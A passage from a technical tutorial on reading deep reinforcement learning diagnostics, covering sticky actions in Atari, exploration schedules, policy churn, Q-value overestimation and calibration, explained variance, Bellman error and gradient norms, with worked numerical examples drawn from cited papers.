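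Machado and colleagues illustrate this with an algorithm called the Brute. It stores every sequence of actions it has tried, follows the best one so far and occasionally takes a random action to look for a better one. In an earlier comparison under different rules, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

Their remedy is sticky actions. At every time step there is a 25% chance that the environment ignores the agent's new action and repeats the previous one. A memorised sequence with ten changes of action then has only a 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 6% chance of running exactly as planned, whereas an agent that watches the screen can correct itself. The researchers trained both kinds of agent for 50 million frames and averaged the last 100 training episodes:

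| Game | Brute, no randomness | Brute, sticky actions | Deep Q-learning, no randomness | Deep Q-learning, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

When the games had no randomness, the Brute scored about twice as much as deep Q-learning at Asterix and Space Invaders. With sticky actions, the Brute lost at least 60% of its score in every game, while deep Q-learning's scores changed little. The Brute's scores at Seaquest and Space Invaders fell below the random scores that Mnih and colleagues had published (110 and 179), though those were obtained under different rules.

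Simpler kinds of randomness work less well. If each game starts with a random number of do-nothing actions, the rest of the game is still deterministic, and algorithms like the Brute still do well. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones can ruin good play in a game such as Q*bert, where one wrong move can send the agent off the pyramid.

The Brute uses reward to improve, so it has learned in a narrow sense. Testing a trained agent with sticky actions shows whether it can also respond to what it observes. The old rules can also inflate ordinary agents' scores. Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow, which combines six improvements to deep Q-learning, with sticky actions, no signal for lost lives and all 18 joystick actions available. Its median score, as a percentage of the human world record, fell from the 4.20% originally reported to 2.61%. Because they changed all three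 settings at once, the drop can't be attributed to sticky actions alone.

### Flat curves despite learning

A flat return curve doesn't prove that an agent has stopped learning. When an agent trains against itself in a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss, so the average return over both sides is zero in every game, whether the players are beginners or experts. TD-Gammon, for example, reached a superhuman level at backgammon through this kind of self-play. Progress shows up in games against a fixed opponent, such as a frozen copy of the agent from earlier in training. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, an agent that wins 90% of its games against the frozen copy and loses the rest averages 0.8 in those games, while its self-play average remains zero.

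Sparse rewards also flatten the return curve. *Training Metrics*, part of the documentation for the reinforcement-learning library RLinf, notes that when the reward arrives only on success, the return stays near zero until then and is "not very informative during training". It recommends logging the success rate instead, but that needs many episodes too. If an agent's chance of success rises from 0.01% to 0.1%, about 90% of 100-episode windows will still contain no successes. Even an agent that succeeds 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing 100 times in a row. A measure of partial progress, such as how close the agent gets to its goal, can show improvement earlier, though an agent that gets closer may never reach the goal.

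In a third situation, the tasks get harder as the agent improves. Some training methods choose levels to suit the agent's current ability. One method that Obando-Ceron and colleagues tested favours levels with a high value of p(1 − p), where p is the agent's chance of solving the level. This value is largest at p = 0.5, so a method that always found such levels would hold the training success rate at about 50% however skilled the agent became. The researchers therefore also measured how many tasks the agent could solve from a separate human-designed set. For any changing curriculum, the Syllabus page similarly recommends testing the agent regularly on tasks drawn uniformly, ideally from a set it has never trained on.

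A return curve can also rise and then flatten because the agent has found a safe way to avoid losing. In the Atari games Pitfall and Tennis, random exploration brings far more negative reward than positive. Toromanoff and colleagues report that agents learn to do nothing, which in Tennis means never serving. Their return climbs from below zero to zero and stays there. The reward has taught the agent to beat random play, but the agent hasn't learned to play the game and only matches the constant do-nothing policy described earlier.

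## Separating learning from the exploration schedule

The return an agent collects during training depends on how good its preferred actions are and on how often it takes them. The exploration schedule controls how often it takes them, and the schedule changes regardless of whether the agent learns. As exploration decreases, returns can therefore keep rising for thousands of episodes after the agent has stopped improving.

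### What the schedule does to the curve

Under this rule, called ε-greedy, a random action may also be the top-rated one, so an agent with two actions takes its top-rated action with probability 1 − ε/2.

Mnih and colleagues lowered ε to 0.1 over the first million frames and held it there for the remaining nine million. OpenAI lowered it to 0.1 over the first million steps and to 0.01 over the next 24 million, and found that the schedule greatly affected performance.

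Suppose an agent in the choice task prefers A at every step and its weights never change. Its average reward per step is 0.6 × (1 − ε/2) + 0.4 × ε/2, so its average return is 12 − 2ε. A frozen agent that always prefers B has an average return of 8 + 2ε.

| ε | Frozen agent that prefers A | Frozen agent that prefers B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 11.8 | 8.2 |
| 0.05 | 11.9 | 8.1 |

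The first agent's curve rises 95% of the way from random to perfect play without any weight updates. The rise is still good evidence that the agent prefers A, because exploring less helps an agent only if its preferred actions beat random ones. But it is not evidence that the agent is still improving. The second agent's falling curve could likewise be mistaken for a training failure, when it falls only because reduced exploration exposes a bad preference the agent already had.

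In the choice task, you can calculate the return G that the agent would get without exploring. The logged return R is a weighted average of G and the random policy's return of 10, so G = (R − 10ε)/(1 − ε). A logged return of 11 at ε = 0.5 and one of 11.9 at ε = 0.05 both give G = 12. The correction magnifies noise, tenfold at ε = 0.9. It is exact only because each choice affects only its own reward.

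In most tasks, a random action affects what happens next, so the return curve can bend sharply as ε falls. Suppose that half of all random actions are mistakes in the 200-step task where a single mistake ends the attempt. An agent whose greedy actions are always correct then succeeds in (1 − ε/2)²⁰⁰ of its attempts, which is 0.004% at ε = 0.1, 0.6% at ε = 0.05, 37% at ε = 0.01 and 90% at ε = 0.001. Its curve would stay near zero for most of the schedule and then rise steeply, as if the agent had suddenly learned the task, even though its weights were fixed throughout.

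Exploration can also hide learning. Q-learning estimates the value of acting greedily (always taking the top-rated action) even when the agent takes other actions while collecting data. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), which describes a teaching tool, reports an experiment in which agents trained for 600 episodes on a small task with ε fixed at 1. The agents acted entirely at random, so their training returns could not improve, but their greedy policies eventually reached the best possible return, though more slowly and less steadily than those of agents that explored less.

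Ranking schedules by training returns also confuses the effect of learning with the effect of lowering ε. In *DQN Performance with Epsilon Greedy Policies and Prioritized Experience Replay*, Perkins, Escobar and Green (2025) compared several schedules on CartPole by the reward logged during training. They suggested that rapid decay tends to work better, but found that results differed substantially between runs. Fast decay has an advantage in such a comparison even if it doesn't improve learning. For example, two frozen agents with the same preference for A could each play 1,000 episodes of the choice task. If ε falls from 1 to 0 over 500 episodes for one and over all 1,000 for the other, their average returns are 11.5 and 11.0.

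### Three remedies

The simplest remedy is to evaluate the agent at a fixed, small ε. Mnih and colleagues did this for their progress curves, pausing training to run each agent for 10,000 steps at ε = 0.05, regardless of the training schedule. With ε fixed this way, the frozen agent that prefers A scores 11.9 at every evaluation, so its curve is flat. The constant-action reference needs the same ε, which lowers the score for always choosing A from 12 to 11.9.

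Zero is the obvious choice for ε during evaluation. *Deterministic Exploration via Stationary Bellman Error Maximization* (2024) uses it, averaging 10 episodes without exploration every 2,000 steps and plotting them separately from the training returns. But on Atari, according to Machado and colleagues, ε-greedy policies tend to outscore greedy ones, so many published evaluations keep a little randomness. The same amount of randomness may ruin scores on other tasks. At ε = 0.05, the flawless agent in the 200-step task would look like a failure. If the right value is unclear, it is worth reporting scores at both zero and one small value.

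Some researchers avoid the problem by training without random actions. *NFQ2.0* (2025), which revisits an early neural version of Q-learning on a cart-pole task, reports that ε = 0 worked about as well as ε = 0.1. Each training run could then also serve as the evaluation of the previous policy, halving the number of interactions with the system. The result applies to a setup in which the designers had shaped the reward to guide the agent.

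The next remedy is to plot ε on the same chart as the return, which takes almost no effort. Both lines need the same horizontal axis, because a schedule usually counts steps while many return plots count episodes. If the return stops rising when ε stops changing, the schedule may have caused the rise. The schedule can't explain a rise that continues while ε is constant, as it was for 90% of training in Mnih and colleagues' runs. With OpenAI's schedule, ε is still changing after 20 million steps, though the remaining change is small.

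The frozen-agent control tests whether learning continued past a given point. At that point, the researcher copies the agent and stops all weight updates in the copy, while the original keeps training. Everything else, including the exploration schedule and the logging code, continues unchanged for both. The gap between their return curves shows how much training has raised returns since then.

Suppose the split comes at ε = 0.5 in the choice task. If the agent already prefers A at every step, both curves climb from 11 to 11.9, and further training has added nothing. If it prefers A at only 10 of the 20 steps, the frozen copy stays at 10 for any value of ε, while an agent that goes on to learn the other 10 steps reaches 11.9. Smaller gaps take many episodes to detect. With the same test as before, a gap of 0.5 needs about 1,250 episodes from each agent.

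Running the exploration schedule on a frozen, untrained agent measures how much of the entire curve the schedule alone could have produced. The test needs a few dozen networks because the result depends on the initial weights. The curves would climb to 11.9 for half of the untrained two-weight networks described earlier and fall to 8.1 for the other half.

In a companion control, the agent runs its usual training step but always acts at random. *Dopamine* (Castro, Moitra and colleagues, 2018), a paper on a software framework for Atari agents, includes example code for a deep Q-learning agent that does this. This agent's returns pass through the same logging code as a normal agent's, so if they rise, the fault is in the logging, as with the short-episode error.

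### How much the schedule matters in practice

The effect can be negligible. Castro and colleagues plotted training scores against scores from separate evaluation periods, averaged over five runs. They found a minimal difference and concluded that training curves were enough. The difference was small largely because of their default settings, in which ε reaches 0.01 after the first million frames and is 0.001 during evaluation. In the choice task, that gap in ε would change the return by 0.018 points. The result is weak evidence about the period when ε is still falling, or about agents that keep ε at 0.1.

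The exploration schedule visibly affected returns on a lunar-landing task in *Inverse Policy Evaluation for Value-based Sequential Decision-making* (Chan, De Asis and Sutton, 2020). Deep Q-learning agents trained for 500,000 frames, with ε falling from 1 to 0.01 over the first 25,000 steps. The return, averaged over 30 runs, had a large and consistent dip at about the time ε reached its final value. An agent that adjusted ε in each state, according to how consistent its Q-values were, improved much more steadily.

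A dip like this has at least two possible causes. The agents' preferred actions may have been worse than a mixture of preferred and random ones, as with the agent that prefers B. Or the loss of varied data may have disrupted training. A frozen copy made just before the dip would help distinguish these causes, since it would also dip in the first case but hold steady in the second.

Training curves can also suggest learning when the trained agents perform poorly. Iradukunda, Élégbédé and Gaba (2026), in *Intelligent resource allocation in wireless networks via deep reinforcement learning*, trained agents to set the transmission power for each user of a simulated wireless cell. They lowered ε from 1 to 0.05 over the first half of training. With three users, the logged reward rose as ε fell and then levelled off, and they interpreted the plateau as convergence. In evaluation, however, the agents'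 average throughput was 2.72, against 2.22 for random allocation, and the difference was not significant over ten seeds (p = 0.13). With five users, the agents averaged 3.66 and random allocation 3.71.

The agents' reward was throughput minus 0.1 for every watt sent. The published throughputs imply that random allocation with three users earns about 177 per episode and that always sending 2 watts to each user earns about 247. In a separate comparison of four slower schedules, the agents' logged reward finished at about 195. The agents had probably learned something, but their rising reward curve did not show that always sending 2 watts to each user would have earned more.

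### Policy churn

Watching the policy itself might seem a way round these problems, since the agent's top-rated actions don't depend on ε. But in deep Q-learning, the policy churn described earlier keeps changing them, with or without improvement. Schaul and colleagues define the change between two policies π and π′ in a state s as

W(π, π′ | s) = ½ × Σₐ |π(a | s) − π′(a | s)|

which is the amount of probability that moves from some actions to others. For greedy policies, W is 1 if the top-rated action changes and 0 if it doesn't, so its average over many states is the fraction of states in which the agent switched. If the agent in the choice task switches from A to B at two of its 20 steps, the average is 0.1 and its greedy return falls by 0.4. In the null version, the same switch has no effect on the average return.

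The researchers measured churn by comparing the network with its older copy when the copy was exactly one update behind. The top-rated action switched in about 9% of states per update in one agent and 6% in another with a quite different design, broadly in line with the 10% quoted earlier. Practitioners had guessed that a change of this size would take anywhere from one update to a million. Over the ten million updates of a typical run, the top-rated action in an average state changes about a million times. By comparison, an image classifier learning to recognise handwritten digits changed its label for the average image about ten times.

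The cause appears to be noisy updates to a network whose weights are shared across all states. Training on a batch of 32 records can shift the Q-values of unrelated states, and a small shift is enough to reverse the order of two actions with nearly equal values. Churn fell sharply when the researchers trained a linear function instead of the deep network. It stayed high when they held the training data fixed or replaced the moving targets with actual returns.

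Churn also affects what the agent experiences, because an agent whose preferences keep changing tries many different actions. Schaul and colleagues tested this on Atari games by switching off each source of exploration separately. They removed most of the churn from an agent's behaviour by having it act with an older copy of its network, refreshed only every 120,000 frames.

| | Acts with the current network | Acts with the older copy |
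|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.01 | Baseline | Worse in some games |
| ε = 0 | Good performance in many games | Collapse in most games |

All four versions kept the usual decay of ε during the first 2% of training, so none learned entirely without random actions. After that, either source of exploration was often enough, but removing both was usually disastrous. Setting ε to zero during training therefore leaves exploration in the returns, and scoring one fixed copy of the weights removes it.

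Churn continued late in training even in Pong, where play was arguably already optimal. Many switches in the top-rated action don't lower the score, since a game may offer several routes to the same place or ignore the joystick while a character is falling. An unchanging policy is more informative than a changing one, because an agent whose top-rated actions never change in any state it visits can't be improving its greedy policy.

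Later work found that churn can harm learning. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (Tang and Berseth, 2024) describes a cycle in which an update for one batch changes the network's outputs for other states, and the changed values and actions then bias the next updates. Adding a penalty for changing the outputs on a separate batch of data reduced churn and improved either learning speed or final performance in both value-based and policy-based methods.

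This is still compatible with the finding that churn helps agents explore. Schaul and colleagues found that refreshing the copy of the network that chooses actions about every 1,000 updates kept most of the benefit, so their agents' policies changed far more often than exploration required.

*Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) gives an example in which changing the policy more slowly led to a better one. It trained PPO agents to cross a grid of four rooms. Errors in the value network led the standard agent to avoid the bottom room, which lies on the best route. A modified version kept the same target policy until its estimates of that policy's value settled. It replaced the target policy only 40 times in 195 rounds of training, and it found the optimal route.

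## Checking Q-value trajectories against real returns

The exploration schedule can distort returns because the agent has to act to collect them. Q-values avoid this problem because a researcher can compute them with the network without the agent taking a step, but they are only predictions. A rising Q-value curve may mean that the policy has improved, that the predictions have caught up with rewards the agent was already collecting, or that the predictions have become too high.

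### The average highest Q-value

Mnih and colleagues collected a fixed set of states by running a random policy in each game before training, then tracked the average of the agent's highest Q-value in each state. This average estimates the discounted reward the agent would collect by following its policy from those states.

The Q-value curve is smoother than the return curve because it is measured on the same stored states however much the agent's behaviour changes. The measurement also involves no random actions or rewards, so the curve changes only when the network's outputs change.

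The researchers described the rise as "relatively smooth improvement to predicted Q". They saw no divergence (Q-values growing without limit) in any of the seven games and concluded that their method could train large networks stably. The curves are better evidence of stable training than of better play, which the researchers established separately from game scores. The metric is also limited because its states were collected by a random policy, which rarely gets far into a game, so most of them probably come from early play.

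### Rising predictions without a better policy

Suppose an agent in the choice task acts at random throughout training, and its network learns the value of that random policy. The network's outputs start near 0, and its training target is the reward plus the average of the older copy's two Q-values at the next step. Suppose also that the network fits its targets fully before each refresh of the older copy.

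After the first round, the two Q-values at every step average 0.5, because the older copy contributes nothing yet. The average at step 1 then rises by 0.5 each round and reaches 10 after 20 rounds, with A at 10.1 and B at 9.9. The plot shows a smooth climb from 0 to about 10, while the agent's returns average 10 throughout.

An agent that learns to play perfectly ends up predicting a value of 12 for the starting state. Up to 10 of those 12 points could come from the network learning to predict the value of random play. The direction of the curve also depends on the initial weights. If the untrained network had predicted 15, the curve would have fallen as the agent learned. A horizontal line at the random policy's value, here 10, makes the plot easier to interpret, because only a rise above that line could reflect a better policy.

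### Why taking a maximum inflates Q-values

Even a rise in Q-values above the line may be an error. Deep Q-learning uses the highest Q-value in the next state to compute its training target. If the Q-values contain random errors, the highest one is more likely to be too high than too low, so the target is too high on average.

The size of this bias is easy to work out when all m actions in a state have the same true value and each estimate has an independent error, spread evenly between −u and +u. The largest of m numbers drawn evenly between 0 and 1 averages m/(m + 1). Stretching that range to run from −u to +u gives

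average overestimate = 2u × m/(m + 1) − u = u × (m − 1)/(m + 1)

The overestimate is u/3 with two actions and about 0.89u with the 18 joystick actions of an Atari game. The target multiplies it by the discount factor γ.

In the null version of the choice task, let the errors lie within ±0.5 at each step. The highest Q-value at step 20 is too high by 0.5/3, or 1/6, on average. The target at step 19 includes that excess, and taking the maximum there adds another 1/6. After 20 steps the excess is 20/6 ≈ 3.3, so the agent's predicted starting value is 13.3 in a task where every policy averages 10. Errors within ±0.5 are ordinary, since their variance is 1/12, the same as that of an average of 12 noisy rewards.

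The excess grows with the length of the task. If the episode never ended and γ were 0.99, an excess of 1/6 per step would add up to (1/6)/(1 − 0.99) ≈ 17. Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* that more data and larger networks can't simply remove the errors that cause the excess, because training on small random batches is imprecise.

van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, credit the formula for evenly spread errors to work by Thrun and Schwartz in 1993. They add a lower bound that makes no assumption about how the errors are spread or whether they are independent. Suppose again that all m actions have the same true value, that the errors sum to zero, and that the mean squared error is C, which is above zero. Then the highest estimate exceeds the true value by at least

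L = √(C/(m − 1))

With two actions, the errors must be +√C and −√C, so the excess is exactly √C. For more actions, suppose that every error were below L. The errors sum to zero, so at most m − 1 of them can be positive. If n are positive, they sum to less than nL, and the absolute values of the negative errors have the same sum. The squares of the positive errors then total less than nL², and those of the negative errors less than n²L², which makes less than n(n + 1)L² in all. This bound is at most m(m − 1)L² = mC. But the mean square is C, so the squares must total exactly mC, and therefore at least one error must reach L.

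As the number of actions grows, the bound shrinks but the typical overestimate rises. They move in opposite directions because the bound describes an extreme case, in which one action's value is estimated far too low and all the others slightly too high. *ADDQ* (2025) proves a separate lower bound for a small bandit task with normally distributed reward noise, which holds for any exploration rule that tries the actions often enough.

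Overestimation does not always harm the policy. For example, adding 3 to every Q-value leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged. Harm comes from errors that differ between actions, as in the real version of the choice task. With the same ±0.5 errors, A's lead of 0.2 cuts the excess to about 0.085 per step, and the predicted starting value is 13.7. The errors also rank B above A in 32% of choices, so the greedy policy averages 12 − 20 × 0.32 × 0.2 ≈ 10.7. The prediction is 3.0 too high and exceeds the 12 that perfect play would earn.

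### Overestimation on Atari

Van Hasselt and colleagues trained deep Q-learning agents on 49 Atari games for 200 million frames each. At intervals, they averaged the agent's highest Q-value at each step over 125,000 steps of evaluation play. After training, they ran the best policy and measured the discounted returns it obtained from the states it visited. If the predictions had been accurate, the average Q-value would have ended training at the level of these returns, but deep Q-learning overestimated them in all 49 games, by varying amounts.

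In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the Q-value estimates rose so steeply that the researchers plotted them on a logarithmic scale. Scores in both games fell when the overestimation began, so the rising average Q-value would have wrongly suggested that the agents were improving.

The researchers tested whether overestimation caused the damage by changing only the training target. In Double DQN, the current network picks the action in the next state and the older copy supplies that action's Q-value, so an action that the current network overestimates by chance is less likely to inflate the target. The median human-normalised score rose from 93.5% to 114.7%, and the raw score in Asterix rose from 6,012 to 15,150. This is good evidence that overestimation was holding the agents back, since the other settings were already tuned for deep Q-learning. The change didn't help in every game. In Centipede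 the score fell from 8,309 to 4,139, and in Pong the original agent played optimally despite slightly overestimating.

Double DQN reduces overestimation of Q-values but does not eliminate it. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, tested it on 57 Atari games with sticky actions and found that it still overestimated in every game except Montezuma's Revenge, where the agents earned no reward. Double DQN evaluates actions with an older copy of the network that selects them, so the two tend to make the same errors. The paper's own method trains two Q-functions, each of which evaluates the actions the other selects. It reduced overestimation relative to Double DQN in 42 of the 57 games and scored higher in 47.

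Agents that overestimated less sometimes played worse. The main version of the method, which shares most of its network between the two Q-functions, scored 31% above Double DQN overall. A version with two separate networks overestimated much less, and often underestimated, but scored only 23% above Double DQN. Giving each of the separate networks its own store of training data lowered the estimates further and substantially harmed performance. The amount of overestimation is therefore a poor way to rank agents, although it does show how far to trust their Q-value curves.

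### Comparing predictions with returns

Checking whether predicted values match the returns that follow is called calibration. Nagarajan and colleagues measured it during every evaluation phase, so they could follow the error through training. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Stop updating the weights and play complete episodes with a very small exploration rate (they used ε = 0.001).
2. At each step, record the Q-value of the action taken and the reward, clipped in the same way as during training.
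3. When the episode ends, work backwards from its last step. The return from each step is its reward plus γ times the return from the next step.
4. Average the Q-values and the returns over all recorded steps, and subtract the average return from the average Q-value.

A positive result means the Q-values overestimate the returns. To check the Q-values of the held-out states instead, a researcher can restart the simulator from each stored state, if the simulator allows it, and run the current policy from there.

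The two averages must use the same discounting and reward clipping. A perfect agent in the choice task averages 12 per episode, but with γ = 0.99 the correct prediction at step 1 is 10.9. With clipped rewards and no discounting, the correct prediction is 9.0, as calculated earlier. You can also catch some overestimates without running extra episodes. With rewards clipped to at most 1 and γ = 0.99, no return can exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so any Q-value above 100 must be too high.

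Returns from episodes that hit a time limit need a correction, because the agent would have gone on collecting reward. Nagarajan and colleagues added the discounted Q-value of the last state to these returns. This correction relies on the predictions being tested, but that mattered little because no evaluation episode reached the 30-minute limit in 37 of the 57 games. They also discarded episodes cut short by the end of the evaluation phase, which slightly biases the sample towards short episodes.

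Returns from neighbouring steps share most of their rewards, so the precision of the average return depends mainly on the number of episodes. The noisy agent in the choice task predicts 13.7 and earns 10.7. With 100 episodes, its average return from step 1 has a standard error of about 0.45, so the gap of 3.0 is too large to be sampling error.

An average can also hide errors that cancel, such as predictions that are too high early in an episode and too low near its end. Plotting the prediction against the return for each step would reveal them. A rank correlation between predictions and returns measures whether the network at least ranks states correctly. In experiments by Obando-Ceron and colleagues, this correlation fell most on the largest physics tasks, where the agents also performed worst. Limiting the size of the critic's weights and changing its loss function kept the correlation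 higher and improved returns, though the researchers did not claim that the better ranking caused the gain.

A Q-value curve can be flat and accurate while the policy still has room to improve. For example, an agent that always takes B in the choice task and predicts a return of 8 is perfectly calibrated. Ren and colleagues show how training could settle on such a solution. In their two-state example, the best action earns 1.1 per step for ever, while the alternative leads to a state that earns 1 per step. With γ = 0.99, the best policy is worth 110. When they added random errors of up to ±1 to double Q-learning's estimates, they found two further stable solutions, worth about 100 and 101. In both, the predictions match the true value of a policy that often takes the worse action.

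### Explained variance and the value loss

When an agent has a critic, the logs often report how well it predicts returns. The standard measure is explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − Var(G − V) / Var(G)

where G is the return that followed a state and V is the critic's prediction for that state. A perfect prediction of every return scores 1, a constant prediction scores 0, and a negative score is worse than a constant. Because the formula uses variances, it ignores any error that is the same in every state. A critic that predicts 3 too much everywhere scores the same as an accurate one, so explained variance can't replace calibration.

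Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, rewrote the formula as

explained variance = (S − E) / (S + N)

where S is the variance of the true values across states, E is the variance of the critic's errors and N is the average noise in the returns. The sign therefore shows whether the critic beats a constant prediction. The size also depends on the noise, which no critic can predict.

In the choice task, a perfect critic for the random policy has S = 8.3, E = 0 and N = 10.6, which gives a score of 0.44. It reaches this score because returns are larger when more steps remain, even though the policy chooses at random. A higher score also doesn't necessarily mean a better policy. A perfect critic scores 0.53 for the policy that always takes A and 0.34 for the one that always takes B, but subtracting 1 from every reward swaps these scores, even though A is still the better action by the same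 margin.

Explained variance is more useful for deciding whether a critic helps training. Pan and colleagues trained language models with PPO on the box-pushing game Sokoban. Explained variance stayed low for about the first 150 training steps, while the success rate was low and unstable. To test whether a bad critic causes bad performance, they added random noise to the outputs of a fully trained critic on the game FrozenLake. Performance fell steadily as the noise increased and collapsed at the highest level, where explained variance was far below zero. They then built a method that uses the critic only when explained variance is positive and otherwise uses the batch's average return. This method had the highest success rate on all four of their tasks, including 60% on Sokoban against 31% for ordinary PPO.

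Explained variance and performance can still move in opposite directions:

- *Experience-Handoff Reinforcement Learning for Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that explained variance was above 0.95 late in each run of one PPO variant, after its reward had collapsed.
- In *EasyPPO* (2026), one critic's explained variance stayed positive while performance on a search task declined.
- In *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (2026), which includes experiments on a landing task, explained variance dipped at about the time the agents began to land consistently.

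A dip in explained variance can be a good sign because a policy that suddenly improves makes the critic's old predictions wrong. But in *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), the paper's method overtook a rival on held-out questions at about the point where its critic's explained variance first passed 0.60. The paper measured explained variance on held-out episodes every 50 training steps. This is safer than using the training batch because a critic can memorise the returns it has trained on.

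The value loss, usually the critic's mean squared error, is harder to interpret because it depends on the scale of the returns. Doubling every reward quadruples the loss. In the choice task, noise in the returns gives even a perfect critic for the random policy a loss of 10.6 if its targets are the full returns.

A lower loss may even come from less informative predictions. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) examines language models that receive a single reward R at the end of a response, with no discounting. Every position in the response then has the same target, and the loss splits into two parts:

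loss = (average prediction − R)² + variance of the predictions within the response

The second part penalises any variation in the predictions. Suppose a response earns R = 1 and the critic's predictions rise from 0.2 to 0.5 to 0.8 over the course of the answer. The loss is 0.25 + 0.06 = 0.31. A critic that predicts 0.5 throughout has a loss of 0.25, although its predictions carry no information about the answer. Over enough responses, accurate predictions still have the lowest average loss, but the paper identifies this penalty as one reason why critics' predictions flatten in practice.

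The critic's targets may also differ from the returns. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, studied agents whose targets combined the critic's previous predictions with a correction based on recent rewards. On Walker2d, the critics fitted these targets closely, even for data they had not trained on, but their predictions differed from the actual returns by about 50%. The critics still helped, as agents trained with them earned almost ten times as much reward as agents trained without any baseline. An inaccurate critic is therefore not evidence that an agent has failed to learn.

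### Small errors between neighbouring predictions

The loss in deep Q-learning has a similar weakness, because it compares one prediction with another. The Bellman error is the TD error for a given state and action, averaged over the noise in rewards and next states. It is zero everywhere only if all the Q-values are correct, so it looks like a good measure of accuracy.

Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, show why a small Bellman error can accompany large mistakes. Apart from its sign, the Bellman error equals

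error in Q(s, a) − γ × average error in Q(s′, a′)

so errors in the same direction largely cancel. With γ = 0.99, a network whose Q-values are all too high by 1 has a Bellman error of only 0.01. If each Q-value is instead wrong by 1 in a random direction, the average size of the Bellman error is 1. A network whose Q-values are all too high by 100 also has a Bellman error of 1. In general, at this discount, an average Bellman error of 1 is compatible with an average error in the values of anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

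Missing data makes the problem worse. Suppose every Q-value in the undiscounted choice task is too high by 3. At steps 1 to 19, the prediction and its target are both too high by 3, so the Bellman error is zero. The error is nonzero only at step 20, where the target is the reward alone. If the stored data contained no final steps, the Bellman error would be zero throughout.

Fujimoto and colleagues tested this on five simulated robots. They trained networks to predict the returns of a fixed expert policy, using data from noisier versions of that policy. One method minimised the Bellman error directly, while the other, like deep Q-learning, repeatedly fitted the network to targets from an older copy of itself. The table gives the results for the noisiest data, in which half the actions were random, with the Bellman error as a mean square and the value error as a fraction of the average true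 value.

| Robot | Bellman error, direct method | Value error, direct method | Bellman error, older-copy method | Value error, older-copy method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.09 | 0.50 | 144 | 0.25 |
| Hopper | 0.23 | 0.63 | 170 | 0.22 |
| Walker2d | 0.26 | 0.43 | 35 | 0.21 |
| Ant | 0.35 | 0.56 | 343 | 0.30 |
| Humanoid | 0.07 | 0.63 | 484 | 0.10 |

On every robot, the method with the far smaller Bellman error made worse predictions. On Humanoid, its Bellman error was about 7,000 times smaller, but its value error was six times larger.

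A smaller Bellman error went with more accurate values when the data came from the expert policy itself and the researchers compared networks trained by the same method. Deep Q-learning rarely meets the first condition because its stored data come from many earlier policies and from random actions, so a falling loss still needs checking against real returns.

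## Measuring per-layer gradient norms and what they show

Gradient norms are easy to log, but noise can make up most of their value. When it does, an agent with nothing to learn can produce almost the same curve as one that is learning.

### Computing and recording the norm

For a layer with k weights, the gradient norm is

‖g‖ = √(g₁² + g₂² + … + gₖ²)

where gᵢ is the derivative of the loss with respect to weight i. The norm for the whole network is the square root of the sum of the squared layer norms, so two layers with norms of 0.3 and 0.4 give a network norm of 0.5. The largest layer dominates this total. If one layer has a norm of 10 and another 0.001, the network norm is 10, and a log of that number alone would hide the fact that the second layer receives almost no gradient.

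A layer's gradient norm also depends on how many weights the layer has. If every derivative is 0.01, a layer with 10,000 weights has a norm of 1 and a layer with 100 weights has a norm of 0.1. Dividing each norm by √k, where k is the number of weights in the layer, gives the root-mean-square derivative, which is 0.01 for both layers.

The norm is best recorded after the software computes the derivatives and before it clips them. Gradient clipping guards against huge updates by multiplying every derivative by c/‖g‖ when the network norm ‖g‖ exceeds a limit c. With a limit of 1, the network norm after clipping is 1 whether it was 5 or 500 before. Clipping also makes each layer's recorded norm depend on the other layers. If one layer's norm jumps to 10 while another's stays at 0.4, clipping to 1 cuts the second layer's norm to about 0.04, which looks like a collapse even though that layer's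 gradient hasn't changed.

Even without clipping, how far the weights move depends on the optimiser as well as the gradient. Plain gradient descent changes each weight by the step size α times its derivative. Adam, a common optimiser, keeps a running average m of each derivative and another, v, of its square, and moves the weight by about α × m/√v. If every derivative were 100 times larger, m and √v would both be 100 times larger and the step would stay the same. Two layers with gradient norms of 0.001 and 10 can therefore move equally far, unless the smaller derivatives are nearly as small as the tiny constant that Adam adds to √v to avoid dividing by zero.

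With Adam, a weight's step depends mostly on how consistent its derivative is. A derivative that is the same at every update moves the weight by α each time. If the derivative is pure noise, the typical step under Adam's usual settings is about 0.23α, so the weight still moves, but in no particular direction. Logging the norm of each layer's weight change at each update is therefore also useful. Dividing it by the norm of the layer's weights gives the relative change.

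### Why correct Q-values still have gradients

In deep Q-learning, the loss for one record is the squared TD error δ², where δ is the target minus Q(s, a). Training treats the target as fixed, so the gradient is

∇(δ²) = −2δ × ∇Q(s, a)

A layer's norm for that record is thus 2|δ| times the norm of ∇Q in that layer. It depends on how far the prediction is from its target and on how strongly the layer's weights affect the prediction.

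The simplest Q-function for the choice task is a table with 40 weights, one for each action at each step, so the derivative of a Q-value with respect to its own weight is 1. If the table is perfect, δ is the reward noise, which has a standard deviation of 1, so the root-mean-square gradient (the square root of the average squared gradient) is 2 for a single record.

If the table is untrained and all its weights are 0, every target and every TD error equals the reward. If the agent also acts at random, the average squared reward is 1 + (0.6² + 0.4²)/2 = 1.26, so the root-mean-square TD error is 1.12 and the gradient is 2.24. The size of a typical gradient differs by only 12% between a perfect agent and an untrained one. Multiplying all the rewards by 10 would make both gradients ten times larger.

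### Signal and noise in the squared norm

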